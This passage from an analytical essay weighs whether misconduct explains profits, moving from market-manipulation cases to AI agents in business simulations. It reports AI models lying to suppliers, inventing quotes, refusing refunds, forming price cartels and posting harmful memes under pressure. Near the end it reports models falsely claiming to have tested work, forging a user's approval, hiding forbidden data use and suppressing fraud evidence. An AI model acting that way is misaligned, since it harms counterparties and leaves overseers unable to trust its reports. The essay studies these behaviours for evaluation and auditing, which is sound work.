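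SEBI issued the order without first hearing Jane Street, and it temporarily barred the firm from trading in India. It lifted the bar after Jane Street put the ₹4,843 crore in escrow until the case is over. The tribunal reserved its decision on 21 October 2026, and no ruling had been reported by early December. The decision will cover only which records SEBI must disclose. SEBI describes the case as still at the investigative stage, so nobody has yet decided whether Jane Street manipulated anything.

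### Cal-Maine and the price of eggs

Cal-Maine is the largest egg company in the United States. From 2022, bird flu repeatedly struck American farms, which have to destroy a whole flock when the virus reaches it. Cal-Maine lost relatively few hens, and its profits rose sharply, to about $510 million in the quarter that ended in early 2025. A year later, with eggs plentiful again, its quarterly profit had fallen 90 percent to $50.5 million, according to Cal-Maine Foods (2026).

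People have given three reasons for these profits, all of which may be true. Cal-Maine may have kept the virus out better than others, benefited from a shortage it did nothing to cause, or helped push prices higher than the shortage alone would have.

Suppose an egg producer sells 100 dozen eggs that cost $1.60 a dozen to produce. In a normal year the price is $2 a dozen and its profit is $40. Then bird flu strikes other farms, the price doubles to $4, and its profit rises to $240. If the virus had killed a tenth of its hens too, it would have sold 90 dozen and, ignoring fixed costs, still made $216. Avoiding infection therefore added only $24 to its profit, and most of the gain came from the higher price. If coordination between producers accounted for 40 cents of that price, it added $40.

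Cal-Maine's results fit this pattern. In the record quarter, its egg prices were about 80 percent higher than a year earlier, while it sold only about a tenth more eggs, partly because it had bought another producer. So its low infection rate can't explain most of the increase in profit, though it may reflect good management. The company says it has spent more than $88 million since 2015 on protecting its flocks from disease. Luck may also have helped keep the rate low, since wild birds carry the virus and a single outbreak can destroy more than a million hens. An outbreak in Texas in 2024 led to the loss of about 3.6 percent of Cal-Maine's flock.

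The main question is therefore why prices were so high. People buy nearly as many eggs when prices rise, so losing even a modest share of the country's hens can make eggs much more expensive. In March 2025 the American Egg Board, an industry body, attributed the disruption and volatile prices to bird flu. Its statement is quoted in *Habash v. Urner Barry* (2025), one of several private lawsuits against egg producers.

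The federal government and 17 states made a different allegation in June 2026, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2026). Many supermarkets buy eggs under contracts whose prices follow daily quotations from Urner Barry, a market reporting company that bases them partly on bids and trades on a small online exchange. The complaint alleges that between June 2022 and March 2025, Cal-Maine and two other producers, Versova and Hickman's, agreed to bid on the exchange in ways designed to raise the quotations.

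The alleged method resembles the one in the Jane Street case. A producer's bid on the exchange costs it nothing unless someone accepts. If the producer buys one dozen there for every 20 dozen it sells under contract, it can overpay by 20 cents for that dozen and still come out ahead if the quotation rises by more than a cent.

Much of the complaint consists of messages between the companies. In October 2022, a Cal-Maine executive allegedly texted the head of Hickman's, "We are bidding up. Let's hold it today." That December, the head of Hickman's urged the others to bid "early and often" so that the market reporters would see "diverse bidding" when they logged on. That morning, the three companies submitted dozens of bids, while everyone else combined submitted fewer than six. Urner Barry raised its quotations the same day.

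Some of this could be innocent, because several large producers had promised customers more eggs than their own hens laid, and a company that needs eggs during a shortage will bid high and often. But that need is hard to square with one episode at Versova. On 22 December 2022, when sellers began to accept some of the company's bids, an executive there allegedly said that a colleague should delete them, although accepted bids would have supplied the eggs. This is evidence about Versova, however, and the case against Cal-Maine has to rest on Cal-Maine's own messages and trades.

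The strongest evidence against Cal-Maine may be from August 2023. A Cal-Maine executive told Versova that Urner Barry's reporter "needs premium trades to hang her hat on". The two companies then made three private trades at above-market prices, and Cal-Maine sent the purchase orders to Urner Barry. Urner Barry's quotations outside California had not moved since 26 May, but they rose each day from 9 to 11 August. Bird flu poorly explains the change because it was not striking large egg farms that summer. Still, egg prices often rise in August as schools prepare to reopen, and we can't tell from three days of rises how much the trades contributed.

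The complaint also notes that quotations fell sharply from their February 2025 peak after the companies learned of the investigation on 5 March. This is weaker evidence, because the peak came before the companies knew of the investigation and farmers were replacing lost hens in the same months. Claims Journal's *Cal-Maine, Others Poised to Settle DOJ Egg Pricing Probe* (2026) gives a price of $2.19 a dozen for May 2026, nearly 65 percent below the high. A recovering flock would lower prices whether or not anyone had manipulated them.

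The government never mentions bird flu in its complaint and doesn't estimate how much the bidding raised prices. In response, Cal-Maine Foods (2026) denies all wrongdoing, says that most of the quoted messages came from a single former employee, and maintains that the messages did not affect egg prices in any market. It blames bird flu, the pandemic, weather and inflation for the price rises. Even if the company is right about the effect on prices, that wouldn't answer the legal charge that competitors agreed to manipulate a price.

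No court has tested either account. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) would end the government's case against each company without a trial or an admission. Cal-Maine paid no fine, but agreed to pay the states $1.5 million, donate 30 million eggs and follow compliance and reporting rules for five years. The three producers together will pay $3.3 million and donate 53 million eggs (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Egg producers will pay $3.3M and donate 53 million eggs*). Cal-Maine earned about $510 million in one quarter, so its payment is too small to show whether it expected to win or lose at trial.

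The settlements need a judge's approval, and the government's case page still listed them as proposed when it was updated in August 2026. Approval would mean that the judge considers the terms to be in the public interest, not that the allegations are true. The private lawsuits are separate. In February 2026, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation sent them to one federal judge in Wisconsin for the stages before trial (*Transfer Order*, 2026).

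These suits go further than the government's by also accusing producers of using bird flu as a pretext to limit egg production, according to *In re Shell Eggs Antitrust Litigation*, a page by Berger Montague, a law firm for the plaintiffs. The firm adds that the plaintiffs' economists have found price rises that supply, demand and costs can't explain. Their analysis would be an egg-market version of the California benchmark, and it will face similar objections about what the model left out.

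### Which evidence separated the explanations best?

**Internal records** come first. A recorded telephone call can show whether a power station broke down or was switched off to order, which an outage figure can't. Messages can also show whether a bidder wanted the eggs or wanted the reporter to see the bid. They can't show whether a plan worked, because a trader may take credit for a price rise that would have happened anyway. A lack of messages may only mean that the company was careful.

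When nobody wrote the plan down, the best substitute is **trades that make sense only if someone else loses**, because an outsider can find them in trading data. The investigator has to look at everything the firm held, since a trade that loses money may be a hedge, an ordinary mistake or one side of an arbitrage. These explanations are unlikely for Enron's circular schedules. They are more plausible for Jane Street's trades, which is why the size of each side and the way the firm placed its orders matter so much. An investigator should be able to apply the same test to the complete order history of an AI that trades or sets prices.

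**Idle capacity during a shortage** ranks third. This evidence points to a particular company, and comparing companies with different incentives strengthens it, as the comparison with Duke did. But the investigator has to check that the capacity was really available, and the company usually knows much more about that.

**Cost benchmarks** rank fourth for identifying a culprit, though they would rank first for estimating the damage. Without one, nobody could have said that scarcity and higher costs explained about two-fifths of California's extra spending. But investigators who rely on a benchmark will mistake any cost it omits for misconduct, and any manipulated price it includes for a legitimate cost.

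**Timing** is the least reliable evidence. A crisis changes many things in the same few weeks, so almost any action by a firm will come shortly before some change in prices. Timing is most useful when the market is otherwise quiet and the firm chose the date itself. Even then, an investigator should check what prices did on similar dates when the firm did nothing.

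## Does an AI's misconduct explain its profits?

Tests of AI managers can reveal misconduct without showing that it raised profits. In several widely reported experiments, AIs running profitable businesses lied to suppliers, fixed prices or ignored customers. The misconduct may have produced the profits, but cheating can also lose an AI money or make no difference to its earnings.

The counterfactual that matters here is the same AI running the same sphere honestly. It splits private gain into two parts:

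private gain = (AI as it behaved − same AI behaving honestly) + (same AI behaving honestly − reference manager)

Suppose an AI earns $10,000 but would have earned $9,500 honestly, and the manager it replaced would have earned $6,000. Its private gain is $4,000, of which misconduct contributed $500. If it would have earned $10,500 honestly, the misconduct cost it $500. Replacing the whole manager, as CEO Arena does, measures only the $4,000 total.

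### Vending machines

The best-known evidence on conduct comes from Andon Labs, which later ran the test with 15 real businesses. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced a simulation in which an AI runs a vending machine. The main problem then was incompetence, and every model had runs that failed, for instance because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order.

Under the current rules, set out in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the AI starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and handles complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it. It is instructed that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. In the single-player version, the AI has no competitors. In the Arena version, several AIs run machines at the same location and can email and trade with each other, but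 each gets its own score.

In July 2026 the Arena had three competitors: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) relays TechCrunch's account of one episode. All three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty.

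Opus went on to break 11 truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Opus also invented competing quotes when it negotiated with suppliers. The Japanese site TechFeed adds that Opus abandoned one agreement with Kimi and didn't tell it for a week, while both of Kimi's rivals undercut its prices. Opus offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

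The number of broken truces is a poor measure of harm. An agreement to keep prices up hurts customers, so breaking one may help them even as it hurts the rival who trusted it. An AI that joins a price cartel and sticks to the agreement breaks no truces, but it may do more damage than one that breaks the agreement.

TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both report that Opus finished this competition with an average of $11,182. Andon Labs' leaderboard shows that this figure, a record at the time, is actually Opus's single-player score. In the Arena, according to TechFeed, Sol averaged about $7,400, Opus about $7,000 and Kimi about $3,200. Opus had no rivals in the single-player test, so broken truces cannot explain any of the $11,182. Opus did break truces in the Arena, but it came second there.

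### Newer models

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) tested three later models in September. The researchers counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model when it wrote, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. The balances below are single-player averages, while the descriptions of conduct cover both versions of the test:

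| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, ignored refund requests, proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
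| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |

The model that never lied earned the most, so an AI can do very well in this test without lying. But the models also differ in ability, so the table doesn't show that lying is useless. Lying may have earned GPT-6 Sol some of its $14,428, or the model may have earned that much despite lying.

Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Its refusal to collude can't explain why it earned almost $2,000 less than Opus 5, because those balances come from games with nobody to collude with. In the four Arena games, where cartels were possible, Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094, GPT-6 Sol $10,530 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. Opus 5 did not play in those games, so they can't show how much refusing cartels cost.

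### Do the AIs that misbehave earn more?

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned more in the Arena than Claude Opus 4.7. Each received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. GPT-5.5 paid all of them and Opus paid none. Opus also invented price quotes, while Andon Labs found that the prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were real. This is good evidence that an AI doesn't need to cheat suppliers and customers to beat one that does. But GPT-5.5 took part in price cartels in those games, so the results don't compare an honest AI with a dishonest one.

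The ranking also depends on the version of the test. In the single-player test, Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 and GPT-5.5 averaged $7,524. Someone could use those scores alone to argue that misconduct raises profits, or the Arena scores alone to argue the opposite.

Claude Opus 4.8 seems at first to show that good behaviour is expensive. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, and that the researchers found none of the deception they had seen in other recent Claude models. It also earned much less. But the same report describes many ordinary mistakes:

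- It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership".
- It often left its machine mostly empty.
- In the Arena, it priced Coke well above its competitors and kept the price there after sales stopped.
- It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

None of these is related to honesty. Opus 4.8 also did much better when the researchers had it reason less before acting, though it still did worse than Opus 4.7. They suspect that long reasoning filled its working memory and made it forget things.

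Opus 4.8 may have paid suppliers more because it was honest. Opus 4.7 got them down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and some of that discount may have come from quotes that Opus 4.7 invented. Opus 4.7 may also have been better at bargaining.

Misconduct and poor results can go together too. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena games in which Claude Fable 5 started every price cartel and finished last of three. GPT-5.5, which never accepted an invitation to join one in these games, finished ahead of it.

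Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment outside the simulator, in which seven AIs each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Together they sent 2,797 spam emails, and one billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, but none of them earned any revenue. The researchers voided the invoices immediately, so we don't know whether anyone would have paid.

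### Who gains from a cartel?

Comparing the members of a cartel with a rival who refuses to join can give the wrong answer about whether collusion explains the members' profits, even if all of them are equally capable. The rival also benefits from the higher prices, and may get most of the benefit.

Here is an invented example with three vending machines, whose owners all pay $1.50 for a drink. Without a cartel, each charges $1.70 and sells 100 drinks a day, for a profit of $20. Then two of them agree to charge $2.15. The third refuses, but sees that it can now charge $2.10 and still be the cheapest:

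| | Price | Drinks sold | Profit | Profit without the cartel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each cartel member | $2.15 | 40 | $26 | $20 |
| The refuser | $2.10 | 200 | $120 | $20 |

Collusion raised each cartel member's profit by 30 percent. In another case of interference, it also multiplied the refuser's profit by six, although the refuser had done nothing wrong. An observer who compares only the three machines' profits will see the refuser earning almost five times as much as each member, and may wrongly conclude that collusion doesn't pay. In the Arena, where customers nearly always pick the cheapest option, GPT-5.5 could likewise have gained from a cartel it had refused to join.

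### What a single dishonest act is worth

Analysts can estimate the profit from some kinds of misconduct. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games, while Sol paid $655 and still won. If both totals cover the same six games, matching Sol's refunds would have cost Opus about $108 a game, or 1.5 percent of its average balance. Opus may have received more complaints than Sol, and paying refunds might have brought some customers back. But ignoring refund requests was probably not the main source of its profits.

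Lies to suppliers may be worth more, because the price of stock affects every sale. According to Claude World, an unofficial site about Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month only from them, though it had also been buying from the supplier's competitors. The supplier cut its price by 40 percent.

The timing suggests that the lie worked, but it may not account for the whole 40 percent discount. Suppliers in this simulation start with high prices and expect to negotiate, so an honest request might have got a 30 percent discount. The lie would then have added only 10 points.

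### Harmful posts under pressure

A better comparison keeps the AI the same and changes its situation. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) had ten models act as investors in internet memes. In each round, the model read about a real viral event, picked one of several memes, chose an online community to post it in and earned points based on simulated votes. Some of the memes were harmful, meaning they contained slurs, mocked a disability, presented invented claims as fact or called for violence. In a high-pressure version, the model also learned that it had to reach a target to stay in the market.

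Under pressure, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 15 percentage points. If harm reliably earned points, their returns should have risen too, but returns rose for four models and fell for six. GPT-5.1's harmful choices rose from 39 percent to 61 percent, while its return on investment fell from 351 to 55 on the researchers' scale.

Moderation probably explains much of the difference. Among the six models whose returns fell, the share of posts that simulated moderators removed rose by 9 to 30 percentage points. Among the other four, that share fell for two and rose by 5 and 12 points for the other two. An AI that posted harmful memes and earned a lot may have been lucky that moderators missed them. The samples are also small. GPT-5.1's percentages are consistent with just 23 choices in each version, so a few more or fewer removals could have changed its return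 considerably.

Pressure may also have changed other choices the AIs made, such as which communities they posted in. To isolate the effect of the harmful memes, an analyst could replace each one in an AI's record with a harmless meme available in the same round, then recalculate the score. Suppose a harmful meme earns 1,000 points if it stays up and nothing if moderators remove it, which happens 30 percent of the time. It is worth 700 points on average, so an AI that chose it over a harmless meme worth 800 lost an average of 100 points.

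This calculation holds everything else fixed, including the AI's other choices and those of its competitors. That is reasonable for a single AI whose score comes from a fixed formula, but less reasonable in a tournament, where other AIs might have copied a successful harmless post, or a better early score might have made the AI more cautious later. The result also depends on which harmless meme the analyst substitutes. Choosing the best one assumes the AI could have known in advance which would do best, so the average harmless option is a fairer comparison.

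In MemeEconomy's tournaments, agents that behaved ethically finished higher overall. However, the researchers set in advance how much harmful memes could earn and how often moderators would remove them. They chose a removal rate of 30 percent, and at 5 percent, harmful memes might well have been profitable. The experiment is better evidence of what the AIs chose than of whether harmful posts are profitable on real platforms.

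### Forcing one agent to cheat

It is hard to tell from ordinary records whether an AI's high profits depend on how it responds to rivals, because it may never need to respond. If two firms both charge high prices and neither cuts them, nobody sees what would happen after a cut. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) presents a way to make a cut happen.

Under one definition, a cartel's members keep prices high because any member that undercuts the others will be punished enough to make undercutting unprofitable. Two AIs might also charge high prices out of habit, with neither ready to punish the other for undercutting. Both arrangements can produce the same prices and profits, but they call for different remedies. If nobody is enforcing the high price, one firm cutting its prices may be enough to end it.

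The main test works like this:

1. Two AIs run a simulated market, and the researchers save its state, including each AI's history and notes.
2. They copy the market. From then on, both copies use the same random numbers.
3. In one copy, they force one AI to cut its price for a single period, for example by 10 percent. After that, it is free to choose its own prices again.
4. They let both copies continue, and compare the rival's prices in the two.
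5. They also compare how much the AI that made the cut earned in the two copies, over that period and the next four to eight.

Suppose both AIs charge 1.81 and the researchers force one of them down to 1.63 in one copy. If the rival charges 1.63 in that copy in the next period but stays at 1.81 in the untouched copy, it has matched the whole cut and its response is 1. If it charges 1.81 in both copies, its response is 0.

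A firm that cares only about today's profit will still lower its price somewhat when a rival does. In this market, it follows by 0.29 to 0.44 of the rival's cut, so a response above zero doesn't prove enforcement. Tran and Yu therefore look for a larger response, and also for evidence that the cut lost money for the AI that made it.

The copies have to behave alike when nobody intervenes. When the researchers ran the models on their own computers, untouched copies gave the same answer 94 to 98 percent of the time. For models reached through OpenAI's servers, agreement was only 23 to 45 percent. The lower agreement makes the results noisier but shouldn't bias them.

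### Placebos and positive controls

A *placebo* here is an agent that cannot collude, such as one with no rival or one that considers only the current period. If it earns the same high profits as the AI under study, those profits aren't evidence of collusion.

The placebos were particularly useful in a second market, where AIs traded an asset. Traders in a cartel would place smaller orders there to avoid moving the price against themselves. One small trained model earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a cartel would. But its rival didn't react when the researchers forced the model to trade more aggressively, and the model placed the same orders when it traded alone. It had learned to order an amount equal to the asset value printed in its instructions, which happened to be profitable at that market's size.

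Earlier researchers saw that AIs' prices tended to follow what a rival had charged in the previous period, and inferred that the AIs were punishing price cuts. Tran and Yu cast doubt on this inference by finding the same pattern in a placebo, an AI that considered only current profit and so had no reason to punish anyone.

Another test changed the units by multiplying every price by ten, which shouldn't affect a real cartel any more than switching from dollars to dimes would. But the change moved the model Qwen3-8B's prices from far above the monopoly level to about that level. The model was probably following the numbers in its instructions more than the logic of the market.

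*Positive controls* check that the test finds enforcement when it is there. The researchers told some AIs to punish price cuts, and also used simple learning programs already known to do so. The test detected enforcement in both groups. When a rival cheated by cutting its price, the learning programs cut theirs by 1.3 times as much, and the cheating lost money.

### Equal profits, different reasons

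The most useful result involves two pairs of AIs. Tran and Yu trained copies of one small model by *reinforcement learning*, which makes choices more likely if they earned a reward. One copy trained against a rival that always charged whatever the copy had charged in the previous period. Another trained against a cheater that kept undercutting it. Each trained AI then played against a copy of itself:

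| Trained against | Profit, with competition as 1 | Response to a 10% cut | What the cut earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copycat | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A cheater | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The last column gives the gain or loss in units of one period's competitive profit. Both pairs charged nearly the same price, slightly above the monopoly level, and earned nearly the same profit, so nobody could use their accounts to tell them apart.

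The AI in the first pair had learned that its rival copied every price cut, so it stopped making any. It kept its prices high even against a copy of itself, which would not have matched a cut, so either copy could have gained by undercutting the other. The second AI had learned to match a cheater's cuts because this was profitable in training. When two copies of it met, the same habit punished whichever one cut prices, though nobody had trained it to maintain a cartel. If competing firms all bought this model, they could end up in an enforced cartel that none of them had asked for.

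The enforcement was fragile. It appeared in only four of nine training runs, twice by a narrow margin, and in two others the copies undercut each other into a price war. Price cuts of up to 5 percent were profitable even when the rival matched them, while cuts of 20 percent lost money. The finding that the first pair had no enforcement is better supported, since it held in all three runs.

### Plans that the AIs never carried out

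Written plans were no more reliable than profits as evidence of misconduct. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses, and some openly available models did so in up to 16 percent. But only GPT-5.2 retaliated when the researchers forced a price cut.

GPT-5.2 didn't profit much from it either. It reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. Its notes would have proved intent to an investigator, and the forced cut would have confirmed that it acted on that intent, but neither would have shown that it made any extra money.

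MemeEconomy found the opposite problem. When the models judged 92 memes on their own, they called 81 harmful, but inside the market and under pressure, they mentioned harm for only 49 of the same memes. An AI's notes can therefore omit harm that it can recognise, as well as contain threats that it never carries out.

### What the audit can't settle

Tran and Yu mostly trained small models, in markets with just two competitors. A one-period forced price cut would also miss an AI that tolerates a single cut but punishes repeated ones. The test also requires a market that can be copied. To test an AI already at work in a real firm, researchers would have to build a replica of its market, or force price cuts in some of many similar markets and compare those markets with the rest.

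The forced price cut shows only whether rivals' reactions make undercutting unprofitable. An owner may want to know how much a cartel added to an AI's profit over a year. To find that out, the researchers would have to prevent collusion for the whole year and let every AI adapt.

Vending-Bench is a simulation, so researchers could test the AIs' lies in the same way. In one run described by Andon Labs, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told a new supplier by email that it was paying $1.00. The new supplier matched the false price. The researchers could copy the simulation just before that email, replace $1.00 with $1.35, and see what the supplier offers. If the supplier offers $1.20, the lie saved 20 cents a can at the supplier's expense, but if it still offers $1.00, the lie earned nothing.

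They would need to repeat this many times, and also run a version in which the AI has to be honest all year. An AI that can't invent quotes might search harder for cheap suppliers and recover most of the lost discount, so adding up the value of each lie could overstate how much dishonesty added to profits.

Strict rules are a practical substitute for honesty. Faisal reports that in the test with 15 real businesses, the AIs were not allowed to contact strangers to sell to them and had to offer easy refunds. The researchers could measure how much the forbidden methods add to profit by running the same AIs with and without these rules.

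## What can be trusted when the AI supplies the figures or is rewarded by rank?

Judging an AI by how it ranks against similar ones gives it a reason to hurt the other spheres. If the owner also gets the figures for the ranking from the AI itself, the AI may be able to leave that damage out.

### What a comparison filters out

*Relative performance evaluation* means rewarding a manager for doing better than others in a similar position. For an AI, the reward may be a score in training, a goal in its instructions, or the owner's rule for deciding which AI to keep.

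The case for comparison is that it removes luck that everyone shares. Suppose a sphere's result is the sum of three parts:

result = quality of management + shared luck + the sphere's own luck

Subtracting a rival sphere's result cancels the luck both spheres share but adds the rival's own luck. If shared luck has a standard deviation of 20 points and each sphere's own luck has a standard deviation of 5, luck gives a single sphere's result a standard deviation of about 20.6 points. The standard deviation falls to 7.1 points for the gap between two spheres, and to 5.3 for the gap between one sphere and the average of nine others. If the spheres share no luck, comparing two of them makes the measure worse, because the noise rises from 5 points to 7.1.

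Holmstrom (1981), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that comparing people is worthwhile only for the information it provides, and concluded that "Competition per se is worthless". An owner who can measure the luck that managers share in another way, such as by checking the market price of fuel, therefore has less reason to rank them against each other.

### The same reward for harm

Suppose two AIs each run a sphere that would produce 100, and the first AI's reward is its own output minus its rival's.

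| What the first AI does | Own output | Rival's output | Reward | Combined output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Raises its own output by ten | 110 | 100 | 10 | 210 |
| Lowers its rival's output by ten | 100 | 90 | 10 | 190 |
| Raises both outputs by ten | 110 | 110 | 0 | 220 |

An AI rewarded by rank gains as much by lowering its rival's output as by raising its own, so it has reason to do whichever is easier. It gets no reward for choosing the action that produces the most.

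With more spheres, the kind of harm that most benefits the AI depends on the exact reward rule. If the AI is rewarded for its lead over the average of nine rivals, lowering one rival by ten points increases that lead by only about 1.1 points. The AI gains most from harming all nine at once, such as by taking control of a supply they all need. If only first place counts, it may be enough to harm the one rival that is slightly ahead.

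Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argued that when pay depends on comparisons between workers, narrowing the differences in pay reduces uncooperative behaviour. An owner of several AIs could similarly make less depend on which one ranks first. Rewarding combined output would remove the incentive for sabotage, but each AI's reward would again depend on luck that affects them all, and also on its rivals' good work. The owner could instead compare the AI only with spheres it cannot affect.

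### Sabotage in the laboratory

Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, tested how people respond to such a reward. They had 160 students, in groups of eight, spend half an hour printing letters and hand-addressing the envelopes. Some students earned $1 for each envelope, adjusted for quality. Others were paid the same way, but the best producer in each group also won $25. Everyone also counted and rated the others' envelopes. In one version of the contest, these reports affected pay and the prize, so a student could gain by marking the others down.

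The researchers also paid a postal worker, who had no stake in the contest, to count and rate every envelope. The table gives averages per student:

| | Payment per envelope | Contest | Contest in which peer reports count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes produced | 13.65 | 14.78 | 12.30 |
| Adjusted for quality by the postal worker | 11.12 | 12.29 | 9.63 |
| Adjusted for quality by peers | 11.74 | 11.34 | 7.60 |

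The prize alone raised output slightly. Once peers could affect who won, output fell below the level under ordinary payment. Almost 80 percent of peers' counts were correct under ordinary payment, but fewer than half were correct when those counts decided the prize. In nine cases, a student reported that a rival had produced nothing.

Most of the apparent fall in output was false reporting. Adjusted output in the last column is 35 percent lower than under ordinary payment according to peers, but only 13 percent lower according to the postal worker. The researchers attribute the real decline to students trying less hard because they expected unfair counts. That is plausible, but they asked about expectations at the end of the session, when students could already have seen how the others behaved.

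Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, let students choose amounts of effort and sabotage directly. Each group had one employer and three workers, though the instructions in the main version avoided those words. A unit of effort raised a worker's own output by one, and a unit of sabotage lowered each of the other two workers' outputs by one. The costs were:

cost of effort = e² / 70

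cost of sabotage = s² / 20

Starting from the same level, one more unit of sabotage therefore costs 3.5 times as much as one more unit of effort. But the first few units of either cost almost nothing, so a worker who only wants money should do some of both. With a prize 96 points above the losers' pay, the model predicts that each worker will choose 28 units of effort and 8 of sabotage. Each worker then produces only 12 units, because the other two destroy 16 of the 28.

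In the experiment, average sabotage was 5.7 under fixed wages and 11.0 when workers competed for a prize. Effort rose from 24.9 to 37.9, but output rose only from 13.6 to 16.0. The employers chose the pay scheme, so these groups were not random, but comparisons within the same groups also showed more sabotage under contests. Sabotage rose with the size of the prize, but only about half as steeply as the model predicts. It fell when the instructions called it "sabotage".

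### AI agents told that only one can win

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) put AI agents under similar pressure in *The Hunger Game Debate*. Four leading models of the time discussed a task over several rounds. In the competitive version, the researchers told them that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner, and that the loser would get nothing and be removed from the platform. Another AI model rated their answers for "over-competition", which covered exaggerated claims about their own work, inflammatory language, attacks on the other agents and flattery. In some runs, a "fair judge" gave the agents feedback on the quality of their answers after each round.

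| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Zero-sum debate | Zero-sum debate with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard factual questions: over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Hard factual questions: accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Open research questions: over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Open research questions: factual support | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays: over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
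| Persuasive essays: factual support | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Over-competition rose most on the tasks with no single correct answer. Many business decisions and many judgements of an AI manager's work are of this kind. Independent feedback reduced over-competition but did not eliminate it, and also halved accuracy on the factual questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge discouraged the speculative guesses that such questions sometimes need.

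This is only indirect evidence about sabotage. The agents boasted and attacked each other verbally, but they could not damage another agent's business. The instructions also combined ranking with a threat of removal, so the results don't show what ranking would do alone. The agents may partly have been playing the role the instructions described.

These experiments justify a higher prior probability of harm when an AI's reward depends on rank. If such a reward doubled the rate of harm, much as it doubled the amount of sabotage among Harbring and Irlenbusch's students, the prior in the earlier example of 1,000 AI-managed spheres would rise from 2 to 4 percent, and the probability of harm after seeing the pattern from 10 to about 18 percent. The case for investigating would be stronger, but the AI would still probably be innocent.

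### Who supplies the figures?

An investigation is only as good as its records. Imagine that an AI runs a small lender. The owner might use three sources of information:

| Source | Example | How the AI could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's own reports | A monthly summary of loans and refusals | By leaving something out or making it up |
| Logs | Stored messages, decisions and payments | By changing entries, if it has permission, or by acting where nothing records it |
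| Outside measurements | The bank's payment records, complaints to a regulator | By influencing whoever makes the measurement |

An outside measurement is useful only if whoever makes it has no stake in the result. The students who counted their rivals' envelopes were unreliable even though they had not filled those envelopes themselves. The same could happen if competing AIs review each other's work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 45 agents searched for software flaws and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent made the final decision on each finding, which would be a sensible precaution if the reviewers were competing.

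An AI's own reports can be wrong even when it isn't competing with anyone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists several cases from the company's internal use of Mythos 5. The model said it had tested a piece of work from end to end when it had not. It also tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. In another case, it invented a message in which a user approved a change to an experiment, then made the change.

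Anthropic found security-relevant inventions of this last kind in less than 0.01 percent of the responses it monitored. At just under that rate, an AI that produced a million responses a year would still invent something nearly 100 times. Asking the AI to confess may not help much. In Anthropic's tests, its models occasionally hid that they had seen data they were told not to use, and they were less likely to admit it when Anthropic called this "cheating" in the question.

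Some AIs may also interfere with records for their owner's benefit. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested 16 models in a simulated company and found that many chose to suppress evidence of fraud to protect the company's profits.

A clean log is therefore weak evidence if the AI could have edited it. In the earlier example, finding no traces of harm lowered the probability of harm from 10 percent to 2. If the AI could remove most traces, so that a search would detect harm one time in five instead of four times in five, the probability would fall only to about 8 percent. The owner can avoid much of this problem by having a separate system record every instruction, payment and message in a store that the AI can't change.

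### What final scores leave out

Reliable logs are worth the trouble because an AI can reach a good result by harmful steps. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of logs from tests of AI agents and compared what they found with reports from several research organisations. Most such tests record only whether the agent succeeded. The logs showed that some agents had:

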